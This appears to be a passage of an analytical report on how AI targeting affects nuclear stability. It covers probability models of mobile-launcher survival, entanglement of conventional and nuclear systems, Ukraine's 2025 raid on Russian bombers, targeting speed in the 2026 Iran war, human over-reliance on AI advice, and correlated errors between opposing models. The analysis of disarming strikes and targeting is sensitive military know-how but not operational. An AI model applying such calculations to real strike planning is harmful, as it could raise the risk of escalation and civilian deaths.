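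SIPRI expects the large and varied forces of advanced nuclear states to remain fairly secure, but thinks the smaller forces of India, North Korea and Pakistan may become more vulnerable. It attributes part of China's nuclear build-up to fear of American conventional weapons, which SIPRI expects to become more autonomous. Geist and Lohn report that an American programme to find North Korean launchers also worries Russia and China, which fear the same technology could mature into a threat to them.

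### A hundred launchers

Analysts can agree that AI helps to find launchers and still disagree about whether it makes a first strike tempting, as a worked example shows. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers with one missile each, and its enemy has the same chance of finding and destroying each launcher, independent of the others. The table also shows a country with 20 launchers.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of the 100 survives | Average survivors out of 20 | Chance that none of the 20 survives |
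|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | Practically zero | 10 | 1 in a million |
| 90% | 10 | 1 in 38,000 | 2 | 12% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 0.2 | 82% |

An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would destroy about 90 of them and gain almost nothing, because the ten remaining missiles could destroy ten cities. The chance that fewer than four would survive is below 1 per cent. Raising the chance against each launcher to 99 per cent would destroy only nine more on average, but it would give the attacker a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. The last few launchers are therefore worth more to the attacker than the first 90. Schelling's *a*, the loss from striking first, stays very high until the chance against each launcher is close to 100 per cent, then drops steeply. Missile defences make the drop start at a lower chance of destroying each launcher. If interceptors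 stopped half of the surviving missiles, the chance that nothing got through at 99 per cent would rise from 37 to 61 per cent.

Reaching 99 per cent is very hard, because every step of the targeting cycle has to work. If finding, tracking and hitting a launcher each succeed 95 per cent of the time, the overall chance of success is only 86 per cent. To reach 99 per cent overall, each step has to succeed about 99.7 per cent of the time. AI can improve the finding and tracking, but not the reliability of the missiles.

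In practice, the launchers' chances of survival are also correlated. Suppose the software finds 99 per cent of launchers in familiar conditions but only 50 per cent under a new kind of camouflage, and the attacker thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the enemy has it. The attacker then faces a one-in-ten risk that about 50 missiles survive. A leader who took that risk seriously would not attack, however well the software did in tests.

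The country that owns the launchers doesn't know whether the enemy's tracking system is 80 per cent effective or 99, and it may prepare for the worst. Geist and Lohn therefore argue that a nearly effective system could be more dangerous than one that works. A system that is 90 per cent effective is too weak to justify an attack on 100 launchers, but it can frighten their owner into firing early or building more. Geist and Lohn think Russia has already reacted this way. Moscow once expected mobile missiles to keep its forces safe, but doubts about them seem to have led it back to large missiles in silos, which it would have to launch while an attack was still under way.

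A small arsenal makes both calculations worse. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers has a 12 per cent chance of destroying all of them, and a reckless leader might consider attacking at those odds. But Ludvik points out that stronger states have contemplated disarming strikes against small nuclear powers several times, and that none of those crises ended in one. He mainly credits the weaker side's conventional forces, along with alliances, norms and geography. AI doesn't remove any of these, though conventional forces would offer less protection if targeting software also made them easier to destroy.

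### Entanglement

A country can also attack nuclear forces without meaning to. In *Escalation through Entanglement*, Acton studied the command and warning systems of the United States, China and Russia, many of which serve both conventional and nuclear forces. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, and can trigger missile defences against either. In a conventional war, an enemy might disable a satellite only to get its own conventional missiles past the interceptors. The United States would then have lost part of the system it relies on to detect a nuclear attack.

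*Escalation through Entanglement* names two ways this could lead to nuclear war. In *misinterpreted warning*, the side that has lost the satellite mistakes the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. In the *damage-limitation window*, leaders may correctly believe that the war is still conventional but fear that, if it later turns nuclear, they will no longer be able to intercept missiles or destroy them on the ground. They therefore have a reason to act while they still can. Both could happen without AI, but targeting software could make them more likely, because a radar or satellite that helps the enemy's conventional forces will rank high on a list of useful targets, and the data may not include its nuclear role.

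India and Pakistan have this problem with missiles. South Asian Voices warns that rocket, artillery and missile systems can give off similar signatures, so an AI system could confuse them. Pakistan's Nasr, a short-range missile that Pakistan says can carry a nuclear warhead, travels on a truck much like those that carry conventional rockets. If one in ten of the launchers that Indian software classed as conventional had a nuclear role, and India struck 40 of them in a few days, it would hit four nuclear launchers on average, and the chance of hitting none would be under 2 per cent. Indian officers might believe that they had attacked only artillery, while Pakistani officers would see their nuclear launchers being destroyed and have to decide whether India was targeting them deliberately.

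Old data could make the confusion worse. The Indian system reportedly relies partly on archived records, and a Pakistani unit that had conventional rockets ten years ago may now have different weapons. South Asian Voices notes that the American strike on the school in Minab, which killed nearly 170 civilians, reportedly relied on outdated data.

Storing warheads apart from their launchers may leave some time to sort out a mistake. SIPRI reports that India and China typically do this in peacetime, whereas Russia and the United States can launch within minutes of a warning. But a government that fears for its launchers has a reason to bring the warheads out of storage early in a crisis, when such mistakes are most likely. Entanglement can also restrain an attacker. Indian commanders who cannot tell which Pakistani trucks are nuclear may decide to spare them all, and Pakistan may be counting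 on that.

### Ukraine's attacks on Russian bombers and radars

The war in Ukraine includes the only real case of a country using AI-assisted weapons against another's nuclear forces. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched 117 drones from trucks it had smuggled into Russia and attacked aircraft at several air bases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Many of the targets were bombers that can carry nuclear cruise missiles and that Russia was using to launch conventional ones at Ukrainian cities, so the raid was also a case of entanglement.

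The SBU said that operators flew the drones with help from AI. If a drone lost its signal, it continued along a planned route, and its warhead went off automatically at the target. By this account, AI helped with the last part of the targeting cycle. It did not have to find anything hidden, since the locations of Russia's bomber bases are well known and the aircraft stood in the open. The raid therefore provides little evidence about whether software can find mobile launchers in a forest.

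The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, including 34 per cent of Russia's strategic cruise-missile carriers. American officials estimated the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. Satellite pictures showed around a dozen wrecked aircraft, which fits the American figure better. Russia admitted aircraft had caught fire at two bases, and a deputy foreign minister said they were damaged and would be repaired.

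Vladimir Putin told Donald Trump a few days later that Russia would have to respond. On the night of 5 June Russia launched more than 400 drones and more than 40 missiles at Ukraine, and the Russian defence ministry described the attack as an answer to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". Russia had launched attacks nearly as large before the raid. There is no public evidence that Russia raised the alert level of its nuclear forces.

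Ukraine had already attacked a different part of the Russian nuclear system. In May 2024 its drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, and targeted another near Orsk, where the damage was unclear. These radars detect incoming ballistic missiles, but a Ukrainian official told the Washington Post that Russia also used them to track Ukrainian drones and missiles. American officials expressed concern that the strikes could upset Moscow. This was close to the situation Acton had described, except that Ukraine had no nuclear weapons.

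SIPRI links such attacks to Russia's nuclear doctrine, which Moscow revised in November 2024. The revision puts more weight on air attacks, explicitly including drones, as a reason for using nuclear weapons. The 2020 version already listed attacks on critical sites whose loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation. The bomber raid arguably came close to meeting both conditions, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

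Russia's restraint is what Horowitz's argument would lead us to expect from a country with a secure second-strike force. The raid hit bombers, the most exposed part of Russia's nuclear forces, and left its submarines and land-based missiles untouched. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) reports that experts see no imminent collapse in Russia's ability to retaliate, despite some recent strain on its forces. Ukraine also could not have followed the raid with a nuclear strike, so Russian leaders had no reason to fear it was the start of a disarming attack.

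That makes the episode a poor guide to a crisis between two nuclear powers. If American drones had destroyed the same ten bombers, Russian leaders would have had to consider whether American missiles were about to follow. If Indian drones had destroyed a tenth of Pakistan's much smaller arsenal, Pakistani leaders might have wondered how much of the rest would survive. The raid is also not evidence for Horowitz's view over the view that AI targeting has little effect, because both predict that Russia would hold back. Outsiders know only what Russia did in public, so they cannot tell how seriously its leaders considered other responses.

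Russia may also respond more slowly, by changing which weapons it builds. Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, is meant to fly long, roundabout routes that avoid radar and missile defences. If it could reliably get through, it would make Russian retaliation more certain, which many theorists consider stabilising. But if Russia launched it early in a crisis to keep it safe, the United States could mistake the launch for the start of an attack.

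### Human control and target lists

Governments have mostly responded to the nuclear risks of AI by promising to keep humans in control of nuclear use. France, Britain and the United States made this promise in a joint paper for the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle in November 2024, the first time China and the United States had jointly endorsed it. SIPRI found in 2025 that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly said they would keep human control over nuclear use.

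Few binding commitments have followed. In 2025 the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, an international panel of experts, proposed legal limits on AI in nuclear command systems. In spring 2026 Horowitz still described an agreement on human control as something countries could negotiate. American and Chinese officials talked about AI again that May. In September a UN draft on lethal weapons in general reportedly lost its provision on human control.

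Horowitz supports such pledges, which would rule out systems like Dead Hand while still allowing AI to analyse warning data. He recognises that the states least sure of their second-strike forces will be the least willing to sign, because automatic retaliation benefits them most. The four countries he lists as having made the pledge (the United States, China, Britain and France) all have nuclear-armed submarines at sea. A pledge about launch decisions also does not limit the use of AI to track an enemy's launchers. A president could keep full control of the decision and still have to make it while a screen shows the enemy closing in on the last few launchers.

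Protecting the launchers would deal with that fear more directly. Geist and Lohn suggest verifiable agreements not to station weapons suited to a disarming strike within a certain distance of an opponent's mobile missiles. In their model, an attacker without weapons close by would need hundreds of nuclear warheads for such a strike. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) starts from the possibility that sensors and data analysis will expose both mobile missiles and submarines, and lists negotiation to keep second-strike forces viable among the ways of coping. Lieber and Press would warn that an agreement cutting only the number of nuclear weapons leaves fewer targets for the conventional weapons and sensors that threaten them, as the difference between 100 launchers and 20 suggests.

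India and Pakistan already keep some nuclear sites off their target lists. In a 1988 agreement, they promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations and to exchange lists of them every January, and they have kept doing so through several crises. The lists cover fixed sites such as reactors and enrichment plants. Neither country would give the other the position of a mobile launcher, because the other could use it to attack if the agreement failed.

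India and Pakistan could instead agree on which types of target need special care. South Asian Voices proposes that they identify the most sensitive types, require operators to check dual-capable targets against several sources, and use their military hotlines to clear up mistakes quickly. Each army could then program its software to refer anything resembling a Nasr to a senior officer instead of adding it to the strike list. But Pakistan would then have some reason to disguise ordinary rocket launchers as Nasrs, which would give India some reason to doubt every Nasr it saw. Neither country could inspect the other's software to check that it still followed the rule. A ban on stationing strike weapons near launchers would be easier to monitor, because satellites can see air bases, but it might achieve little because much of Pakistan is within a few minutes' missile flight of the Indian border.

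## Does faster targeting leave leaders less time to decide?

Pakistan's leaders would have very little time to judge an Indian missile attack even if neither country used AI. People who fear two-sided AI targeting expect it to shorten that time further, but their argument often confuses *targeting time*, how long an army takes to go from finding a target to firing at it, with *decision time*, how long leaders have to choose whether to widen a war. Software cuts targeting time, though probably by less than some figures from the Iran war imply. Its effect on decision time is less clear, and it could give leaders more time.

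### A missile eight minutes away

If a missile takes 8 minutes to arrive and the defender's staff need 5 minutes to work out what it is and where it is heading, their leaders have 3 minutes to decide. Software that does the same work in 1 minute would leave them 7.

Now suppose the attacker also has AI. Its software finds gaps in the defender's radar coverage, so its aircraft can fire from closer and the flight takes only 4 minutes. The defender's leaders again have 3 minutes to decide.

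| | 8-minute flight | 4-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Staff classify the launch in 5 minutes | 3 minutes left | None; the missile lands a minute before they finish |
| Software classifies it in 1 minute | 7 minutes left | 3 minutes left |

Leaders gain time if the defender's software saves more minutes than the attacker's software cuts from the flight time. But the defender can save at most the 5 minutes that classification used to take, while an attacker who keeps getting closer can eventually remove all 8 minutes of flight time. A government that still classifies launches by hand and has an enemy close by has the least time to decide, and the strongest reason to give its commanders advance authority to fire.

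Leaders also can't spend all the remaining time thinking. If it takes 2 minutes to get a president on the phone, a 7-minute window leaves 5 minutes to decide, and a 3-minute window leaves 1.

The example starts at the launch, but leaders usually have some warning before that. An army that needs two days to find its targets may reveal its plans by flying extra reconnaissance. An army whose software updates its target list every hour could attack with fewer signs, which might shorten the defender's warning by far more than 4 minutes. AI does not hide every sign of an attack, though. The United States built up forces near Iran for about two months before it attacked on 28 February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026).

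### How fast the targeting was in Iran

Most of the figures on targeting speed in the Iran war come from the people who ran the American campaign. Defense One (2026), citing military statements, reported that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day. Later fact sheets from U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, gave running totals of about 6,000 targets for the first 13 days (*Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days*, 2026), more than 11,000 for the first 29 days, and more than 13,000 in the sheet of 6 April.

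| Period in 2026 | Total by the end of it | Average per day in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Over 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| 1 to 12 March | About 6,000 | About 420 |
| 13 to 28 March | Over 11,000 | About 310 |
| 29 March to 6 April | Over 13,000 | About 220 |

The totals are rounded, so the averages are rough, but the pace fell by more than three quarters. If software had set the pace, strikes should have continued at the same rate or sped up as staff got used to the system. The first day probably depended more on preparation. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "the culmination of months and in some cases years" of planning against those targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) notes that the Washington Post partly credited AI for the first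 day's total. Both accounts could be right if staff already had most of the target list and Maven helped them match weapons to it.

Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, told Washington that the military had mostly exhausted its designated targets by July, according to an Axios report cited by O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

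The claims about individual strikes are weaker. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Cooper said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. In the March briefing that Klare quotes, Cooper was talking about sifting data, which is only one part of the targeting cycle. The New Arab's *How AI is transforming how the war on Iran is being fought* (2026) says the whole time between identifying a target and acting on it has fallen from hours or days to minutes, but gives no source.

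Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, said AI had cut the time it takes to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who learns of a missile battery 20 minutes sooner has more time to decide, like the defender in the example whose software classifies the launch. Conley was praising his own command's tool, but his claim is plausible because software can easily speed up message delivery.

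The most precise figure, 11 minutes and 23 seconds, is also the most doubtful. *How AI speeds "kill chain" in US attacks on Iran* (Akita, 2026) reports it as an estimate of the time from acquiring the target to completing the attack in the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The estimate comes from the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank linked to the United Arab Emirates, and Akita gives no method for it. *Countering Misinformation* (2026), by ASL19, a group that works on internet freedom in Iran, estimates that the first missiles or bombs landed about two hours and five minutes after Israeli aircraft took off. It also cites a New York Times report that the CIA knew the day before about the meeting where Khamenei would be. Measured from when planners learned his location, the sequence took many hours. The 11-minute figure is believable if it starts when a weapon's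 sensor locked on, but then it shows little about what AI did at headquarters.

### How long people look at each target

The figure of 20 seconds per target in Gaza comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian news site, in 2024. They said they used the time mainly to check that the person Lavender had marked was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. They also said it had marked as many as 37,000 people. At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through the whole list in about five working weeks and, at that error rate, approve about 3,700 people by mistake. The Israeli military disputes this account of how it uses the system.

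Nobody has published a comparable figure for Iran. Feldstein called the window for review there "exceedingly small" but gave no number. Software that saves analysts time could let them spend longer checking each target, or it could let the army strike more targets. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

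More time to review an AI's advice helps only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with it. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in an experiment published in 2024 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants did a military-style identification task with advice from either a person or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and on how competent the researchers said the adviser was. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the result may not carry over to trained officers, but an army that rushes AI into service will have many officers who know only a little about it.

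Colin Holbrook and colleagues got a starker result the same year. Participants saw ambiguous images and had to decide whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and whether to kill. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, most participants changed their answer, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50, no better than guessing. Neither experiment was designed to show what happens as the time allowed shrinks from minutes to seconds.

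### Ten seconds in Tehran

The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had more time to assess a missile warning in 1983 than many officers would have now. On the night of 26 September, Soviet satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. A missile from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, but his superiors needed an assessment much sooner. Petrov reported a false alarm because he thought an American attack would begin with more than five missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He later said he had been only about half sure. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The system had rated the warning as highly reliable, so faster software using the same data would probably have produced the same false warning sooner.

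The Iranian crew that shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 had much less time. Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq to avenge General Qasem Soleimani, and its air defences went on high alert for an American reply. A few hours later, a crew near Tehran fired two missiles at an airliner that had just taken off, killing all 176 people aboard. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* treats the shootdown as an accident during the alert. A Revolutionary Guard general, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said that the operator mistook the plane for a cruise missile, could not reach his commanders and had ten seconds to decide.

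That account comes from the organisation that shot down the airliner. Iranian investigators later reported that the crew had moved the launcher without realigning its radar, so the airliner's direction on their screen was wrong by more than 100 degrees. A program using that radar alone would have made the same mistake, but one that also checked the airport's departures might have avoided it. The ten seconds mattered because they left the operator no time to check the screen against other information.

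The crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* had several minutes to decide in 1988 and still shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kreps (2025) in *AI on the Frontline*, investigators found that the ship's system worked as designed but the operators misread ambiguous signals under stress. She links this to poor training for such conditions. More time seems to help most when people can check the warning against another source, as Petrov could. All three cases are famous because they ended in disaster or nearly did, so they don't show how often crews get a ten-second decision right.

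### How quickly leaders widened the war with Iran

Political leaders rarely had to act in seconds. The timeline below follows the Congressional Research Service's chronology, with details from the Associated Press's *US launches new strikes on Iran, which fires back at Gulf states* (2026), Chatham House's *US–Iran ceasefire* (2026), Annahar's *Escalation and fragile ceasefire* (2026) and The Journal. The last column gives the most likely reason for the timing.

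| Date in 2026 | Step | What seems to have set the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | The United States and Israel attack; Iran retaliates against Israel and American bases | A long build-up, then a meeting of Iranian leaders |
| 2 March | Hezbollah fires at Israel, which begins a large operation in Lebanon | Khamenei's death and earlier Israeli attacks |
| 7 April | Ceasefire | A deadline set by Trump |
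| 13 April | American blockade of Iranian ports | The failure of talks in Islamabad |
| 7 June | Israel and Iran exchange fire | Fighting in Lebanon |
| 10–11 June | Second round of American strikes; Iran fires at Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan | Stalled negotiations |
| 26 June | American strikes, nine days after a memorandum to end the war | Iranian attacks on merchant ships |
| 7–8 July | The United States hits dozens of targets; Trump declares the ceasefire over | Attacks on three ships |
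| 1 August | Trump cancels a planned attack | Progress he claimed towards a deal, which Iran denied |
| Early September | The two sides exchange strikes again | Iranian attacks on American warships |

Only the opening attack clearly came sooner because a target became available. American and Israeli planners had long intended to hit Iran's leaders in the first wave. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they moved the attack forward when Israel learned that a meeting planned for the evening of 28 February would take place that morning. Stephen, in *How the Iran strike unfolded*, cites a Reuters report that confirmation of the meeting triggered the operation. These accounts credit intelligence agencies, not AI, with learning about the meeting. Trump had given the order about nine and a half hours before the first American strikes, and the forces were already in place. The meeting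 changed the hour of the attack, but probably not the decision to go to war.

The Iranian leaders at the meeting had no time to decide anything. If a government expects its enemy to strike its leaders whenever they gather, it has good reason to let commanders act without them. Faster targeting could therefore lead the other side to delegate even if the attacker's own leaders take weeks to decide.

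The later steps mostly followed talks, deadlines and attacks on ships. Ready target lists may have made it easier for the United States to respond the same day on 7 July, but there is no public record of how long Trump considered that response. On 1 August he called off a planned attack, which is better evidence on whether leaders still have time to decide.

### How quickly India and Pakistan escalated

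The May 2025 fighting moved faster once it had started. The dates come from the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), and the ceasefire details come from McClafferty's *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (2026).

| Date in 2025 | Step | Time since the event it answered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | Gunmen kill 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir | |
| 7 May, after midnight | India strikes nine sites in Pakistan | 15 days |
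| 7 May, early morning | Pakistan apparently shoots down several Indian aircraft | Hours |
| Night of 7–8 May | Pakistan apparently sends drones and missiles into India, but denies it | Less than a day |
| 8 May, morning | India attacks Pakistani air-defence radars | Hours |
| Night of 8–9 May | Both sides send more drones | Less than a day |
| Night of 9–10 May | Pakistan fires short-range ballistic missiles; India strikes more widely | About a day |
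| 10 May, evening | Ceasefire | |

India took longer to launch its first strike in 2025 than in the two previous crises. It waited 15 days, compared with 11 days after an attack on its soldiers at Uri in 2016 and 12 days after the Pulwama bombing in 2019. If the Indian officer's account is right, India had AI targeting in 2025. Three cases cannot prove much, and we can learn little about software from comparing them, because two of the main targets had links to militant groups going back decades and India did not need a detection program to find them.

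AI may have mattered more on 8 May, when India attacked Pakistani radars. According to Indian press reports, India used Israeli-made Harpy and Harop drones, and the Harpy can home in on a radar's signal without an operator choosing the target. Each radar Pakistan lost made later attacks safer for Indian aircraft, which could have pushed Pakistan to act before it lost more. But India said it was responding in the same domain and with the same intensity as Pakistan, and it is unclear whether India would have moved more slowly without these drones.

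McClafferty interviewed 30 experts and former officials from India and Pakistan and concluded that the escalation was mainly deliberate, although accidental and inadvertent escalation remained a risk. Leaders on both sides were bolder because they thought they could fight a limited conventional war without it turning nuclear. They also saw events differently, in ways that more time would not necessarily have fixed. Pakistan publicly denied its drone attack on the night of 7 May, so many Pakistanis saw India's response the next morning as new aggression. The Stimson Center adds that even those who believed India's version may have thought the strikes on Lahore and Karachi were disproportionate.

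### Pauses, hotlines and limits on delegation

A deliberate pause makes most sense for targets that cannot move. The American campaign averaged about 340 targets a day, so checking each one for 20 minutes would have taken about 113 hours a day, or 14 people working eight-hour shifts. Even the first day's thousand targets would have needed only about 42 people, and staff could have checked most of them weeks earlier. If an army has enough qualified people and current data, keeping reviews of fixed sites short is largely a staffing choice. A mobile launcher is different because it can drive 13 kilometres during a 20-minute check at 40 kilometres an hour.

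The strike on the school in Minab suggests that extra time helps only if reviewers use it to question assumptions about the target. According to CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, which Klare describes, American maps did not show that a building on a former military site had become a school. A reviewer who only confirmed the coordinates could have taken an hour and still approved the strike. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such errors often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that armies need to check the results of their strikes afterwards.

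Kreps proposes that staff act at once on high-confidence identifications, send medium-confidence ones for human review and collect more data on the rest. This would save time, but it would let high-confidence errors through without review, such as the false satellite warning that Petrov doubted. A better rule would also require review when a mistake would do great harm, whatever the confidence level.

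Hotlines worked in South Asia when there were hours to use them. India says it used the military hotline on 7 May to tell Pakistan that its strikes were limited to militant sites. Pakistan still regarded the strikes as an escalation, so the call did not prevent the next round. On 9 May, US Vice President JD Vance called Prime Minister Modi to warn of a high probability of dramatic escalation. On 10 May, after US pressure, officers used the same hotline to agree the ceasefire. A hotline is most useful before a launch, for example to explain why drones will soon fly near a border.

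Limits on delegated authority are harder to enforce than to write. According to Iran's own investigation of PS752, the crew lost contact with their command and fired without permission, which the rules did not allow. A technical lock that blocks firing without a code would be stricter, but it would leave the crew unable to fire at a real cruise missile if an enemy jammed their radio. This is why armies usually give air-defence crews more freedom than others, and air-defence crews shot down both airliners.

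Rules for junior officers would also not stop a powerful commander. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 29, 2026* (2026) attributes the early June decision to fire ballistic missiles at Israel to the Iranian commander Ahmad Vahidi, and says he often overruled the president and foreign minister. A government could have a strict chain of command on paper while the person with the most influence over its missiles wants to escalate.

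### Records that could settle the question

Militaries already have much of the data needed to measure targeting time. For each strike, they would have to compare when software flagged the target, when an officer opened the file, when someone approved the strike and when the weapon was fired. They would also have to count the recommendations that officers rejected. Kreps wants every AI-assisted recommendation to include a timestamp, the model version, the confidence threshold and the supporting evidence. That would let investigators distinguish a 20-minute review from a 20-minute wait in a queue.

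Measuring how long leaders take to decide requires different records, showing when they heard of an attack, asked for options, received them and chose. If targeting times fell sharply across several crises but leaders took as long as before, the worry about speed would look much weaker. Evidence that leaders decided faster only when the opponent also had fast targeting software would make that worry much more credible. Governments usually keep such records secret for decades, so outsiders will have to rely on public dates at first. In another India–Pakistan crisis, a first strike much sooner than the 11 days India took in 2016 would be a warning sign, especially if it were aimed at targets that had only just appeared.

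Logs from air-defence and early-warning centres might be the most useful evidence, because they include alarms that never became widely known. Comparing logs from before and after the centres adopted AI would show whether crews use the time it saves to check warnings, or whether their commanders just expect answers sooner.

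## Do the two sides' systems make the same mistakes?

Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet missile warning of 1983 partly because ground radars had not confirmed it. Two opponents' targeting programs could instead seem to confirm each other's errors. If both programs mistake something harmless for an attack at about the same time, both sides raise their alert, each sees the other doing so, and both alarms look more credible than they should. How often that would happen depends on how alike the two programs' errors are. Nobody has published a test of two opposing armies' software, so the evidence comes from calculations, experiments on civilian models and a few cases in which opponents used the same model or the same pictures.

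### Why opponents' programs may err together

Developers usually build an image-recognition program from a *base model*, a network that has already learned general features such as edges and textures from a large public collection of pictures. They then train it further on a much smaller set of military images. Two armies that use the same base model start with the same weaknesses. If the model relies too heavily on the background, for example, both armies' programs may mistake a timber trailer in a forest clearing for a missile launcher.

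The two sides may also train their systems on some of the same military pictures. Photographs of foreign launchers are scarce, and many come from parades, arms fairs and videos of earlier wars that anyone can download. A program trained mostly on pictures of a launcher on a parade ground may miss the same launcher under a net, whichever side owns the program.

Two governments can also make the same mistake because they use the same image, even if their programs have nothing else in common. If both buy a satellite image of a port from the same company, a cloud shadow across a pier could mislead both. Companies such as MizarVision publish images that are already labeled, and anyone who copies the labels also copies any errors in them.

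Armies also steal each other's technology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacking operation, which the company considers consistent with Russian state espionage, that stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it was built. A side that copies its opponent's vision software probably copies some of its blind spots, though it also learns how to exploit them.

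Opponents' errors also differ for other reasons. Each army has secret data and its own sensors, and a radar doesn't make the same mistakes as a camera. Opponents also mostly watch each other, so their programs rarely classify the same object. When they do, a shared mistake alarms both sides only if the object belongs to neither. If both programs take a Ukrainian tank for a Russian one, Ukraine's program raises a false alarm and Russia's misses an enemy tank. If both take an aid convoy for an enemy one, both sides could be alarmed.

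A shared weakness can also make both sides' systems misidentify different objects at the same time. If both programs confuse snow-covered lorries with launchers, each side will see launchers on the other's roads after the first heavy snowfall.

### How correlation changes the risk

Suppose each side's program has the same probability *p* of raising a false alarm about a given event, and *r* is the correlation between the two programs' errors. At *r* = 0 the errors are independent, and at *r* = 1 the programs always err together. One way to picture a value in between is to imagine that on a fraction *r* of occasions the two programs act as one, and on the rest they err independently. When they act as one, both raise a false alarm with probability *p*. Otherwise, both do so with probability *p*². Altogether, the chance that both raise a false alarm is *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*) × *p*², which rearranges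 to:

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The chance that at least one side has a false alarm is 2*p* minus that figure, because adding the two sides' chances counts the shared alarms twice. The table shows the results if each program is wrong about one event in a hundred.

| Correlation *r* | Both sides have a false alarm | At least one side does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 1.99% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% (about 1 in 920) | 1.89% |
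| 0.5 | 0.51% (about 1 in 200) | 1.50% |
| 1 | 1% (1 in 100) | 1% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between the two programs' errors makes a double false alarm 11 times as likely as it would be with independent errors, but it barely changes the chance that at least one program raises a false alarm. If the programs judge 1,000 events during a long crisis, the chance of at least one double false alarm is about 10 per cent with independent errors and over 99 per cent at a correlation of 0.5.

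Whether that makes war more likely depends on how dangerous a double alarm is compared with a single one. Correlation makes two false alarms, one on each side, happen together instead of separately. If a one-sided alarm has a chance *s* of starting an exchange of fire and a double alarm has a chance *d*, correlation replaces two risks of *s* with one risk of *d*. It therefore raises the total risk only if *d* is more than twice *s*.

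Suppose an alarm on one side alone starts an exchange 2 per cent of the time, and alarms on both sides start one 50 per cent of the time. Raising the correlation between the two sides' alarms from 0 to 0.5 then makes an exchange about six times as likely. If an alarm on one side alone instead starts an exchange 30 per cent of the time, the same rise makes an exchange about 8 per cent less likely.

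The known nuclear false alarms of the Cold War suggest that *s* was small when people had minutes to check, since none of them started a war. In a crisis of that kind, correlated errors would probably make things worse. But when two drone swarms are within range of each other, a single mistaken shot may be enough to set off a flash war. Correlation might then help, because fewer separate errors would mean fewer fights.

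The formula assumes that both programs are equally accurate. A large gap in accuracy limits how many errors they can share. If one program errs on 1 per cent of events and the other on 4 per cent, a double alarm can occur on at most 1 per cent of events, and the correlation cannot rise above about 0.49. The weaker program must then make most of its errors alone, so its side still has many false alarms.

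### Experiments on shared errors

The largest measurements of shared mistakes come from language models, because developers have released thousands of them and public leaderboards store their answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if models chose randomly among the three wrong answers. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

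A shared origin explained part of this. On the Hugging Face data, a shared base architecture raised agreement by about 8 percentage points, and a shared developer raised it by about 7. But more accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even if different companies had built them on different designs. In an extreme case on Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

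The 60 per cent measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It is not a value of *r*, which also depends on how often they err on the same question. In targeting, the 60 per cent corresponds to how often two programs that both misread a bus would both call it a missile launcher. If one calls it a launcher and the other a fuel truck, only one side has a reason to fear an attack.

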